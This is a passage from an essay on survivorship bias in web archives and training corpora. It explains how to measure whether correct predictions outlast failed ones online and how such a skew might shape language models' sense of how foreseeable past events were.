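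Accounts of disasters also leave out the warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose that engineers publish warnings about 200 of a country's 1,000 dams. Five dams collapse, including three that engineers had warned about. Journalists investigate the five and report, correctly, that engineers had foreseen 60% of the disasters. The warnings were useful, because a dam with a warning was six times as likely to collapse as one without, but only three of the 200 warnings (1.5%) came true.

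If each of the three vindicated warnings appears in its original report and 20 separate later articles, and each of the other 197 appears only in its original report, then 63 of the 260 documents (three reports and 60 articles) concern a dam that collapsed. That is 24%, about 16 times the true hit rate, although every warning is still online.

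## Measuring the skew with web archives and text corpora

Researchers could use existing archives and search tools to measure the survival ratio r for predictions on the web. They would collect predictions from pages archived before the outcomes, work out which came true, and check which are still online or in a training corpus. This resembles the comparison of old and new versions of the I/B/E/S database, with web pages in place of analysts' recommendations.

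### Collecting and judging the predictions

The sample must come from a source that nobody could change after the outcome, such as earlier Wayback Machine copies or a newspaper's printed back issues, because a search of today's web would miss the predictions that have vanished. *what have we saved* (2014), a post about the Open UK Web Archive, describes a simpler version of the method, which samples archived addresses and checks whether each still works and shows the same content. A study of predictions would also have to find out which ones were right.

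The sample should cover many years and websites. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (2025) describes how researchers chose the addresses for Garg and colleagues' study of link rot. They began with a target of one million addresses for each year from 1996 to 2021 and used several sampling strategies to balance years and sites. They included only HTML pages. A study of predictions would also need PDF files, because many institutes publish their forecasts in reports.

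Next, someone reads the archived text and writes down each claim about the future that has a deadline and a checkable outcome, such as "Unemployment will be above 6% in December 2012". They leave out vague claims like "the labour market faces a difficult year". A second person grades each recorded claim against a source chosen in advance, such as official statistics. Both work from plain text without web addresses, so they can't look up which pages survived. A grader who knew that a page had disappeared might be more willing to mark its prediction wrong, which would raise r even if survival were unrelated to accuracy.

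Researchers should save the text of every page at the start, because archives can lose pages too. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) reports a 14-month test of pages from 17 web archives. At times, none of the test pages from four of those archives would open. The four archives had moved pages to new addresses and did not automatically redirect the old ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 archived predictions, 300 right and 700 wrong, and that 210 of the right ones and 420 of the wrong ones are still online. The survival rates are 70% and 60%, so r = 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17. The hit rate is 30% in the archive and 33% (210 out of 630) on the live web.

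Another sample of 1,000 would give a slightly different answer. Because r is a ratio, statisticians usually calculate its margin of error on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm of r is

√(0.30 / 210 + 0.40 / 420) = 0.049

where 0.30 and 0.40 are the shares that disappeared. Dividing and multiplying r by e^(1.96 × 0.049), which is 1.10, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.06 to 1.28. The apparent hit rate would then be between 31% and 35%.

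The researchers could look for the same predictions in a raw web crawl and in a corpus that a developer filtered from it. The table continues the example with invented counts, assuming that the crawl kept some pages that have since gone offline.

| Where the researchers look | Right predictions found | Wrong predictions found | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | 210 of 300 | 420 of 700 | 1.17 | 1.06–1.28 |
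| Raw crawl | 240 of 300 | 490 of 700 | 1.14 | 1.06–1.23 |
| Filtered corpus, out of those in the crawl | 120 of 240 | 210 of 490 | 1.17 | 0.99–1.37 |
| Filtered corpus, out of all 1,000 | 120 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 1.33 | 1.11–1.59 |

The filtering ratio covers only predictions that reached the crawl, so multiplying it by the crawl's ratio gives the overall ratio, 1.33. The apparent hit rate in the filtered corpus is 120 out of 330, or 36%. The filtering ratio's interval includes 1, so chance alone could explain the skew from filtering.

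These intervals assume that each page survives or disappears independently, which is unlikely if many predictions come from the same websites. In an extreme case, the sample might come from 100 sites with ten predictions each, where all ten have the same outcome and survive or disappear together. The study would then have only 100 independent observations, and the interval for the live web would widen to 0.86–1.58. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the margin of error with whole websites, rather than single predictions, as the units.

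Detecting a small skew requires a large sample. In the study of tweets about the euro, deletion by trading companies could have produced an r of at most about 1.05 even under extreme assumptions. With survival rates of about 60%, researchers would need roughly 9,600 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio that small.

The date when each page disappeared helps identify the cause of the skew. The Wayback Machine often has several dated copies of a page, which show roughly when it changed or went offline. Suppose 270 of the 300 right predictions and 630 of the 700 wrong ones were still online on the day of the outcome. Then 90% of each group had survived to that point, so the whole skew arose afterwards. If the right predictions had already survived better before anyone knew they were right, the cause would have to be something other than the outcome, such as better-funded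 websites.

### Finding predictions in a training corpus

Researchers can search several open corpora without downloading them. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) describes tools for counting and searching text in ten corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama. The search tool finds documents that contain a word, a phrase or a combination of terms, such as a forecaster's name together with "recession" and a year. Some of the corpora, including C4 and RedPajama, also record the web addresses of their documents, so a researcher could look for the original page.

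Exact-phrase search is faster with an index built in advance. *Infini-gram* (2024) made this possible for corpora of a trillion tokens. Its index, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the software can count them quickly.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text from The Pile, the filtered web corpus DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025. The tool counts how often a phrase occurs and retrieves the documents containing it, usually within seconds.

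They used it to check whether test questions for language models had leaked onto the web. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character fragments and calculated the share that appeared in the corpus. They put a question in their most contaminated category if that share was at least 80%. The same method would recognise a prediction even after an editor had corrected a typo. The researchers would still have to retrieve the documents to check whether the fragments came from the same page, as they might not. They would also need a fairly long passage from each prediction, since thousands of people may have written "Obama will win".

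Comparing the indexed crawls with DCLM-baseline cannot isolate the effect of filtering, because DCLM-baseline dates from 2024 and the crawls were made in 2025. A prediction that appears in those crawls but not in DCLM-baseline may have been filtered out, or may have been missing from the older crawls used to build DCLM-baseline. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers need the same crawls that the developer used. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

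*The COUNT* (2026) released counts of short word sequences from all of Dolma 3, another open pretraining corpus. The counts could show whether "predicted the crash" is more common than "failed to predict the crash". But they do not show which document a phrase came from or whether the claim was true, so they cannot replace a search for individual predictions.

Another tool, OLMoTrace, finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). If a model writes that someone foresaw a war, a researcher could check whether it is repeating a sentence from the corpus. A match would not prove that the model learned the claim from that document, and a reworded claim would produce no match.

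All these tools require access to the corpus, but Elazar and colleagues point out that the developers of leading models such as GPT-4 have revealed little about their training data. A study could measure r in open corpora, but r may differ in private ones.

### Counting copies and quotations

Survival measures only whether a prediction is in the corpus, but a model may be trained on one prediction hundreds of times and another only once. The researchers should therefore also count the documents that contain each prediction, including those that quote it after the original page is no longer online.

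Suppose the filtered corpus has 600 documents containing one of the 300 right predictions, and 420 containing one of the 700 wrong ones. Each right prediction then appears in an average of 2 documents and each wrong one in 0.6, a ratio of 3.3. The apparent hit rate among documents is 600 out of 1,020, or 59%, compared with 36% among the distinct predictions whose original pages are in the corpus.

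Many of those documents may be exact duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that duplicates made up about half of the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in The Pile, whose builders deliberately included some sources several times. Counting with and without duplicates would show how much of the skew comes from new articles that quote a prediction and how much comes from copies of the same page.

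Exact search misses reworded quotations. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that also finds phrases with similar, extra or missing words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists. To avoid trying every combination, it extends a phrase one word at a time and drops any version that does not occur in the corpus. In tests on FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

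Phrases with similar wording can differ in meaning. The tool gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, but a forecast of a gold medal is wrong if the athlete wins bronze. People would therefore need to check a sample of the matches. The researchers should also fix the minimum similarity in advance. By default, the tool lowers the minimum until it finds a set number of matching phrases, so it could match a prediction that nobody quoted to loosely related phrases.

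Only quotations published after an outcome can be a response to it. Suppose that before the outcome, the predictions that later proved right averaged 1.5 quotations each and the others averaged 1, and that afterwards the averages were 4.5 and 1. The right predictions were already more prominent, but their advantage tripled once people knew what had happened. This comparison needs publication dates, which most training corpora lack, so researchers might have to find the dates on the original pages.

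Researchers should also read some of the articles that quote a failed prediction. Each one adds another copy of the prediction to the corpus, but readers learn that it failed from only some of them, such as those that mock it.

### Archives capture prominent pages more often

A sample from an archive includes only what the archive copied. Hale, Blank and Alexander (2017), in *Live versus Archive*, used TripAdvisor's pages about London attractions to test how complete the Internet Archive's collection of British web pages was. TripAdvisor keeps old reviews, so they could work out which attractions it had listed in the past. By May 2013 it had listed at least 1,406, and the collection included 340, or at most 24%. The archive had copied 57% of those 340 only once.

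The archived attractions averaged 928 more reviews than attractions in general and had higher star ratings. Museums made up 21% of the archived attractions but 12% of all attractions, while nightlife made up 11% of the archived attractions and 18% of the total. Age may explain part of the difference in reviews, since an attraction listed in 2007 had more time than a newer one to collect reviews and for a crawler to reach it. The study covers one website, but a similar bias could easily affect which predictions are archived if crawlers reach well-known columnists more often than obscure bloggers.

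Estimates of how much of the web has been archived depend heavily on where researchers look for pages. In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) sampled pages from a web directory, a bookmarking site, a link-shortening service and search engines. The share of pages with at least one copy in a public archive ranged from 35% to 90% across the samples. Hale and colleagues argue that even these figures are too high for the web as a whole, because people tend to bookmark and list popular pages.

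Pages that an archive missed may also disappear more often. The Internet Archive sorted the Pew Research Center's full list of 5.4 million addresses into four groups. About 56% were online and in the Wayback Machine, 16% were offline but in the Wayback Machine, 18% were online but not in the Wayback Machine, and 10% were neither online nor archived. By these figures, 22% of the archived pages were offline, compared with 36% of the unarchived pages. A sample drawn from the Wayback Machine could not include the last two groups.

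This affects r if the skew differs between prominent and obscure pages. Suppose that half of all predictions are on prominent pages, where 77% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones survive. On obscure pages, the rates are 60% and 40%. The true ratio of right to wrong survival rates across all predictions is then 1.25. If 80% of the archive's sample comes from prominent pages, the measured ratio will be 1.15. Researchers can correct this by measuring survival separately for prominent and obscure pages and weighting the results by each group's true share of predictions, if they can estimate it.

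The overlap between two archives can help estimate what both missed. Suppose one archive has 300 right predictions and 700 wrong ones. A second archive has 100 right predictions, and 60 of them are also in the first. The first archive therefore seems to hold about 60% of all the right predictions, which implies a total of about 500. If the second archive also has 200 wrong predictions and shares 100 of them with the first, the total number of wrong ones is about 1,400. The true hit rate would then be 500 out of 1,900, or about 26%, compared with 30% in the first archive.

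This calculation assumes that being in one archive does not make a page more likely to be in the other. If prominent pages are more likely to be in both, the overlap will be too large and the estimated totals too low. The error would cancel out of the hit rate if it were equally large for right and wrong predictions. The Wayback Machine and Common Crawl are a poor pair unless researchers exclude the Common Crawl data that the Wayback Machine has loaded. Other archives are much smaller. In one round of collection, *Collecting 16K archived web pages from 17 public web archives* (2019) found 10,572 original pages in the Internet Archive and 1,590 in archive.is, which had the next most. With such a small second archive, the overlap may contain too few predictions for a precise estimate.

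According to the Internet Archive, *The Atlantic* and other publications now block the Wayback Machine. A sample of commentators' predictions from 2026 would therefore need copies from publishers or libraries.

### Registers that keep every forecast

A complete register of forecasts avoids capture bias because it includes them whether or not they attract attention. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus record forecasts before the outcome is known and set rules for how each question will be resolved. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, keep past prices, which researchers can read as probabilities.

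Researchers could search the web and training corpora for quotations of the forecasts in a register. Suppose that, of the events given a 70% chance, 70% happened in the whole register but 82% happened among the forecasts quoted elsewhere. The ratio for quotation would be about 2, meaning that a forecast was twice as likely to be quoted if the event happened. The researchers should check that the register is complete, including any questions that the platform cancelled as ambiguous. People on these platforms may also make different predictions from newspaper columnists, and journalists may quote them less, so the result might not apply to punditry in general.

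A publisher can keep a complete record of its own forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and its publisher grades them all in the following edition. This record includes the misses, but the publisher chooses what to predict and does the grading itself.

Some collections of predictions look like registers but select their entries by outcome. Boys Who Cried AI is an anonymous online archive of predictions about advanced AI. Under its *Methodology & scope*, a prediction can qualify because its date passed without it coming true or because its author retracted it. Because of this selection, a hit rate from the archive would be too low, just as one from pundits' biographies would be too high.

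Registers also need lasting copies of their evidence. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects news relevant to a list of AI predictions and links each item to an archived copy. Some of the links don't include the exact time of the copy, so they could later lead to a different version of the page. Storing the text and date of each prediction in the register would avoid this.

### Pages that moved or changed

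An automated check can count a missing page as a surviving one. Some websites respond to a request for a missing page with an error message or the home page, while their servers report success. Web researchers call this a soft 404, after 404, the usual code for a missing page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 29% of dead links were soft 404s.

In the worked example, 90 right predictions and 280 wrong ones had disappeared. If a program wrongly counted 29% of each group as still online, the survival rates would appear to be 79% and 72%, and r would fall from 1.17 to 1.10. An equal error rate in both groups therefore makes the skew look smaller.

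One remedy is to request a made-up address on the same site. If it returns the same page as the address in the study, that page is probably an error message. This test does not catch parked domains, where a new owner shows advertisements. *SemLink* (2026) proposes software that compares the meaning of texts to find links that work but lead to unrelated content. For predictions, the safest check is to look for the original sentence, because an updated forecast would cover the same subject and could pass a comparison of meaning. A raw crawl needs the same check, because it may contain a message refusing access where the article should be.

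A page that has moved can look as if it no longer exists. *Evaluating Methods to Rediscover Missing Web Pages from the Web Infrastructure* (2009) describes a 2006 conference website that moved within a year, while unrelated content appeared at the old address. The paper compares ways of finding such pages with a search engine, including searching for the old page's title or for words from pages that link to it. Researchers could also search for a distinctive sentence from the prediction.

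A study that checks only the old addresses will count pages that have moved as lost. If 10% of the surviving pages in each group have moved, both measured survival rates fall by a tenth and r stays the same. But if a company moves its successful forecasts to a new press archive and leaves the others behind, the study will underestimate r. Websites may also block the researchers' program but not ordinary visitors, so researchers should open a sample of the apparently dead pages in a normal browser.

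### Vague predictions and labellers who know the outcome

Many predictions are hard to grade even when they have a deadline. The State of AI Report graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partial successes. Its hit rate is 48% if partial successes count as failures, 57% if each counts as half, and 67% if they count as hits. These differences are far larger than the rise from 30% to 33% in the worked example.

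The researchers should choose a rule before they check which pages survived, and then calculate r under the other rules too. They should also report how many predictions were too vague to grade. Leaving those out is reasonable, but the result will apply only to clear predictions. Vague ones may survive at a different rate, since their authors can more easily claim to have been right.

A study of thousands of predictions would probably use a language model to extract and grade them. Most current models were trained on text that reports the outcomes of older events, and many human labellers know those outcomes too. If a bank collapsed in 2008, either might read an earlier statement that "the bank faces serious challenges" as a prediction of the collapse. This would add successful predictions that nobody made, and could raise r if such passages were also more likely to survive.

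One remedy is to separate extraction from grading. One labeller writes down the claim, its deadline and its conditions without seeing the outcome, and a second labeller grades only that summary. A language model with a training cutoff before the event could do the extraction. Researchers could also alter passages to test whether a labeller is using its knowledge of the result. Suppose Smith won an election. A labeller that extracts a firm prediction from "Smith has a real chance", but not from the same sentence with the loser's name, is using that knowledge.

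Ordinary grading errors tend to make the skew look smaller. If labellers randomly misgrade 10% of the right predictions and 10% of the wrong ones, r falls from 1.17 to 1.12 in the worked example. Researchers could grade a random sample by hand to estimate the error rates and correct for them.

### Can models detect hindsight in news articles?

Counting predictions would miss articles that make an event look obvious without quoting anyone. A model could search for these articles, but the *BAIT* benchmark suggests that automated counts would be unreliable. For the benchmark, two trained annotators checked 50 English news articles on subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine for nine features that can bias a reader, including hindsight wording, and a third person settled the final labels. An article does not count as an example of hindsight wording if it describes the uncertainty before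 an event and then says the critics proved right.

The final labels mark hindsight wording in 11 of the 50 articles. Before a third person reviewed their labels, the two annotators agreed more on which articles contained it than they did for any of the other eight features. But they agreed least on which words expressed it, with an overlap score of 0.33 out of 1.

The benchmark tested six models, each with ten labelled example articles. On average they flagged 7.5 articles as having hindsight wording, when 11 actually did. The F1 score, which measures their accuracy, falls with both missed articles and false alarms and is 1 only when there are neither. Five models scored between 0.42 and 0.62 on this feature. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.13 because it flagged an average of only 1.7 articles.

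For example, suppose a model flags nine articles, and five of them are among the 11 that contain hindsight wording. Its F1 score is 2 × 5 / (9 + 11) = 0.50. It has missed six of the 11, and four of its nine flags are wrong.

Errors like these would distort comparisons between groups of articles. If 22% of the articles in a large collection contained hindsight wording, as in the benchmark, this model would flag 18%. If 44% did, it would flag 26%. So if hindsight wording were twice as common in, say, articles about disasters as in articles about elections, it would appear less than 50% more common at these rates. To correct the count, researchers would need to hand-check samples of flagged and unflagged articles in each group, because the error rates might differ between subjects.

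The models' scores are imprecise because only 11 articles contained the feature. The models received a one-line definition of hindsight bias, whereas the annotators had a full codebook, and the researchers did not ask the models to use a reasoning mode. Better instructions or newer models might improve the results.

Even a perfect detector of hindsight wording would find only part of the problem. The Wikipedia articles about disasters, for example, came to suggest more strongly that the disasters were foreseeable mainly because editors added facts. A labeller also cannot always tell from the article alone whether an event really was predictable. Comparing articles with forecasts recorded before the event would help separate justified confidence from hindsight.

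## How a skewed corpus could affect a trained model

Developers change the mix of text before training, and a model can learn different things from text of different dates. So even if we measured r exactly in a web crawl, we could not infer from it how a model trained on that crawl judges the past.

### Filters, duplicates and the mix of dates

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a public web dataset whose developers discarded 90.5% of 248.4 billion documents. Their quality filters rejected 32.1% of the documents that reached them. These filters measure features such as length and repetition, and one rule rejects any document with fewer than 50 words. A one-sentence prediction on its own page would fail this rule, but a long article that quotes it years later would pass. If writers mostly quote predictions that came true, the rule raises r.

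Other filters score each page with a trained classifier. *AboutMe* (2024) compared several of these filters and found that most gave higher scores to websites about news and media, while at least one gave lower scores to personal blogs. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that news and explanatory articles contained the largest share of text rated high quality.

A filter like this could lower r. Among Tetlock's experts, the most prominent were less accurate than the obscure ones. Suppose newspaper columnists are right 25% of the time and bloggers 35%, and each group makes 500 predictions. If the filter keeps 80% of the columns and 40% of the blog posts, the hit rate falls from 30% to 28%, and r is 0.92. On the other hand, *FLUX* (2026) reports that one classifier tends to select documents dense in knowledge about the world. An article explaining a crash afterwards can state more established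 facts than a column speculating about it beforehand, so this classifier may increase the share of retrospective accounts.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) shows why guesses about filters need testing. The researchers trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on altered versions of two corpora. Quality filtering generally improved performance even though it left less text, but they could not predict the benefits from the text's characteristics.

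Removing duplicates should lower r when correct predictions have more copies than incorrect ones. However, *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) explains that many developers deliberately keep near-duplicates because documents that appear often on the web also tend to be of higher quality. Deduplication also misses separate retellings of the same forecast, since two journalists' accounts share few exact phrases.

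Developers can also include a trusted source several times, as the builders of The Pile did. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate for repetition because the quality filter that Longpre and colleagues used rated it above every other part of The Pile. Repeating Wikipedia would hardly affect r among original predictions, because its articles contain few of them, but it would give more weight to its accounts of events. Judging by von der Beck's studies, this would make disasters look more foreseeable but have little effect on how foreseeable elections look.

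The mix of snapshot dates also affects r. FineWeb's snapshots begin in 2013, so any page it contains from before the 2008 financial crisis had stayed online for about five years. Adding snapshots from before an outcome should lower r if failed predictions later disappeared more often than successful ones, while adding later snapshots should raise it if they mostly contribute articles praising the successful forecasters.

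The date a corpus was collected affects how a model trained on it performs. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years. Each year between the training text and the test lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average, even after further training on examples from the same period as the test. None of the tasks involved judging how predictable events were.

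### Why training need not copy the skew

During training, a model receives a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that 20% of passages with a certain beginning continue with "fall" and the rest with "rise". If the model gives "fall" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.2 log q − 0.8 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = 0.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its corpus, but separately for each context. The context can include clues about when someone wrote the passage.

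Suppose a corpus has 100 articles about house prices from 2006, 20 of which predict a crash. It also has 900 articles from after the crash, 720 of which say that experts expected it. Of all 1,000 articles, 74% present the crash as expected, and a model that could not distinguish the two periods would learn something close to that figure. A model that could distinguish them could learn 20% for 2006 and 80% for later years. It could then accurately describe what people believed in 2006, despite the many retellings.

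Recognising a text's date helps a model only if enough representative text from that date survives. If 20 of 100 articles from 2006 expected a crash, and the corpus has all 20 but only 20 of the other 80, the share expecting a crash rises from 20% to 50%, and dating the articles correctly would not correct it.

Later text can preserve information about failed predictions that have disappeared. The phrase "against most forecasts, the government won" implies that most forecasts were wrong, even if none is still online. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, recommend learning from similar sentences, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break," which implies that dropped glasses often break.

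Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tried using such sentences to help early models choose the likely cause or effect of an event. The added sentences usually made the answers worse, partly because the models handled negation badly. Those models were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what a large model could learn from the same sentences.

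### When a model would absorb the skew

A model has more trouble separating periods when text is undated, though it can sometimes infer the date from the content. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) found that fewer than 2.5% of the documents in its Wikipedia collections contained the year they were collected. The researchers still trained a search model to prefer documents from a particular period, using differences in content between the collections.

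Telling when a text was written is harder when language changes slowly. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model only on Chinese texts from before 1840. A preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790, and most of the files had no publication date. The first dating method used the first dynasty name in a book's opening lines, and it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of 502–557. English articles from 2006 and 2010 may be similarly hard to tell apart if they don't mention recent events.

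The wording of a question can also lead a model to answer with hindsight. The question "How foreseeable was the 2008 crisis?" refers to the crisis as a known event, so the most similar passages in the corpus were written afterwards. A model could answer as those later writers did, even if it had also learned what people expected in 2007.

When a corpus contains little about a subject, a model may rely on what is typical of a broader category. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared news coverage of 22 countries with two older models' forecasts of whether conflict deaths would rise by more than 30%. English-language coverage ranged from 0.29 articles per recorded conflict event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it occurred in only 53. For the four countries with the most coverage,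 GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases, missing the five in which it occurred.

The models received only a country's name and a period to base each forecast on. Always answering "no" would have been right 96% of the time for the most covered countries. Adding recent event counts lowered both models' overall scores, which suggests that missing information was not the only problem. But Nemkova did not vary the training text, and the countries differ in many other ways, so the study cannot show that uneven coverage caused the errors.

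### Reporting bias as a tested parallel

Researchers have tested whether models inherit reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" 66,011 times in a collection of web text and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners. In a race with ten runners, 10% win, but wins make up 86% of these mentions, which corresponds to an r of 57.

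They also recount how Cyc, an early project to give computers common sense, wrongly inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database included only famous people from that time.

Shwartz and Choi compared the real frequencies of actions such as breathing and being murdered with the scores three early models gave them. The models learned some things that people rarely state, and gave better estimates than word counts for blinking and eating. But they exaggerated rare events even more than word counts did. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match to real frequencies, word counts scored 2.94 and the models between 3.08 and 3.77. The researchers acknowledge that a model's scores are not direct estimates of frequency.

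Larger models did better on a different test. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, because writers seldom state the obvious. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of a method that picks the colour most often written before the object's name.

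| Method | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counting phrases in Google Books | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 63% | 82% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 65% | 81% |

The two largest models received five example answers before answering. Their success shows that a model need not repeat the most frequent phrase. These models may have learned from longer passages, or from the difference between "a green banana" and "most bananas". Google Books was also only a stand-in for the models' training text.

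In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine pictures and text. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one large dataset usefully described where objects were in relation to each other. People tend to write "a cat and a dog" instead of "a cat left of a dog". Larger models and more data did not reliably produce the missing skills, but captions collected with specific instructions did help.

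Kamath and colleagues suggest that colours are easier because black shoes and a black horse share a colour, so a model can combine what it learns from each. "Before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look quite different, so a model learns little about one from examples of the other.

If a model learns from books about forecasting that confident experts are often wrong, it might apply this to an election for which only the successful predictions survive. But it could not easily learn how often start-ups miss their sales targets, for example, if nearly all the failed forecasts are missing and nobody wrote about them.

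### A training experiment

Researchers could test whether the skew affects a model by training otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in the predictions they contain. Suppose the original corpus contains 180 correct predictions and 140 failed ones, and an archive holds another 280 failed ones. The researchers could prepare four versions of the corpus.

| Version of the corpus | Correct predictions | Failed predictions | Apparent hit rate |
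|---|---|---|---|
| Failures restored from the archive | 180 | 420 | 30% |
| Left alone | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| 140 predictions removed at random | 101 | 79 | 56% |
| All failures removed | 180 | 0 | 100% |

The version with random removals shows whether losing text has an effect by itself. To keep all the corpora the same length, the researchers would add or remove unrelated text from the same years. They would also have to remove quotations of the deleted failed predictions from other pages, or the models could still learn about those predictions. Every version must include the outcomes, since a model cannot otherwise learn which predictions came true.

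The researchers would then ask each model about events that happened after its training text ends. They could describe a new prediction and ask how likely it was to come true, or describe the situation before an event and ask how likely the outcome had looked. If training passes on the skew, models trained on corpora with higher apparent hit rates should give higher probabilities. The researchers could compare the answers with later outcomes and with forecasts that people recorded beforehand.

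Each question should appear in three forms: as if written before the event, without any date, and as if written in hindsight. If a model's answers are accurate for the first form but exaggerated for the last, then it has learned what people expected at the time, but its retrospective answers don't reflect this.

Liu (2026) ran a small experiment of the same kind, using three models of 294 million parameters with the same design but different corpora. Two of the corpora were identical except that one also had 34.3 million characters of court records and books from after the cutoff, an addition of 2.7%. Liu tested these two models on histories that were in neither corpus. Their results were within 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s. From the 1840s, the histories were 10–20% harder to predict for the model without the extra text. A repeat training run of that model differed from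 the first by at most 3% in any decade, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

Predictions may make up far less than 2.7% of a web corpus. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 2.7% would be 2.7 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, too many to grade by hand. The researchers could start with a smaller corpus or exaggerate the skew, as Gupta and MacAvaney did with search data. If even an extreme skew had no effect, a realistic one would be unlikely to matter for models of the same size.

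The experiment would take a manageable amount of computing time. Each of Liu's small models took about four hours to train on one H100 processor, so training four versions three times each would take about 48 hours. Models of 1.3 billion parameters would take about 2,000 A100 hours each, or 24,000 in total. The experiment should include several model sizes, because the colour experiments suggest that large models may overcome a bias that small ones repeat.

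### Models with a fixed knowledge cutoff

Several teams have already trained vintage language models. Their methods could supply the corpora and training recipes for this experiment.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on FineWeb. *A Language Model from 1913* presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on texts from 1700 to 1913.

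*DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Known leakage of later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | Roosevelt's presidency, some details of the Second World War and the United Nations |
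| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | A few later events, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion each | About 100 billion tokens each | Twelve, 2013 to 2024 | None apparent in a test of how predictable the models found text from different years |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Similar to a 1.8-billion-parameter model | 70 billion tokens | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 | None found in a test on US presidents |

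TypewriterLM's researchers traced some of the leakage to library records. For a journal or annual series, the recorded date may be the year of the first volume. A volume on mineral resources that mentioned Czechoslovakia got through because its series had started in 1882.

Low leakage scores can partly reflect poor recall. In a test on historical events, the best-performing version of TypewriterLM correctly gave the year and other details for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, against 0.1% of those after it. For talkie, the figures were 34.5% and 0.0%, although talkie clearly contains some information about later history.

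The test on presidents has a similar weakness. None of the ChronoGPT-Instruct models named a president elected after its cutoff, but all ten models with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 also failed to name Barack Obama as the winner in 2008.

DatedGPT is closest to the web record, because its text comes from an educational selection of FineWeb. Yan and colleagues sorted pages by crawl date, not writing date, so a page in the 2015 set may date from the 1990s. This keeps later pages out of each set, but the older pages in it are still only those that had survived until the crawl.

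Tests with the series have already shown that later knowledge affects forecasts. Yan and colleagues asked models whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. When the model's training data ended before the headline's year, a one-standard-deviation rise in its rating was associated with a 0.28% higher return the next day. When the 2024 model rated every headline, the figure was 0.33%. The comparison measures lookahead bias rather than the effect of survivorship, because it did not vary which earlier pages survived.

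talkie's twin cannot isolate survivorship either. The two corpora differ in subject, style and the quality of the text as well as in date. Levine and colleagues found that ordinary text-recognition software introduced so many errors that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

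### Why surprise is a poor measure of forecastability

Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". For each, they calculated how improbable the model found the text:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

Average surprise per byte (roughly one English letter) rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The measure mixes how likely an event was with how hard it is to predict the words that describe it, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the later events were harder to foresee.

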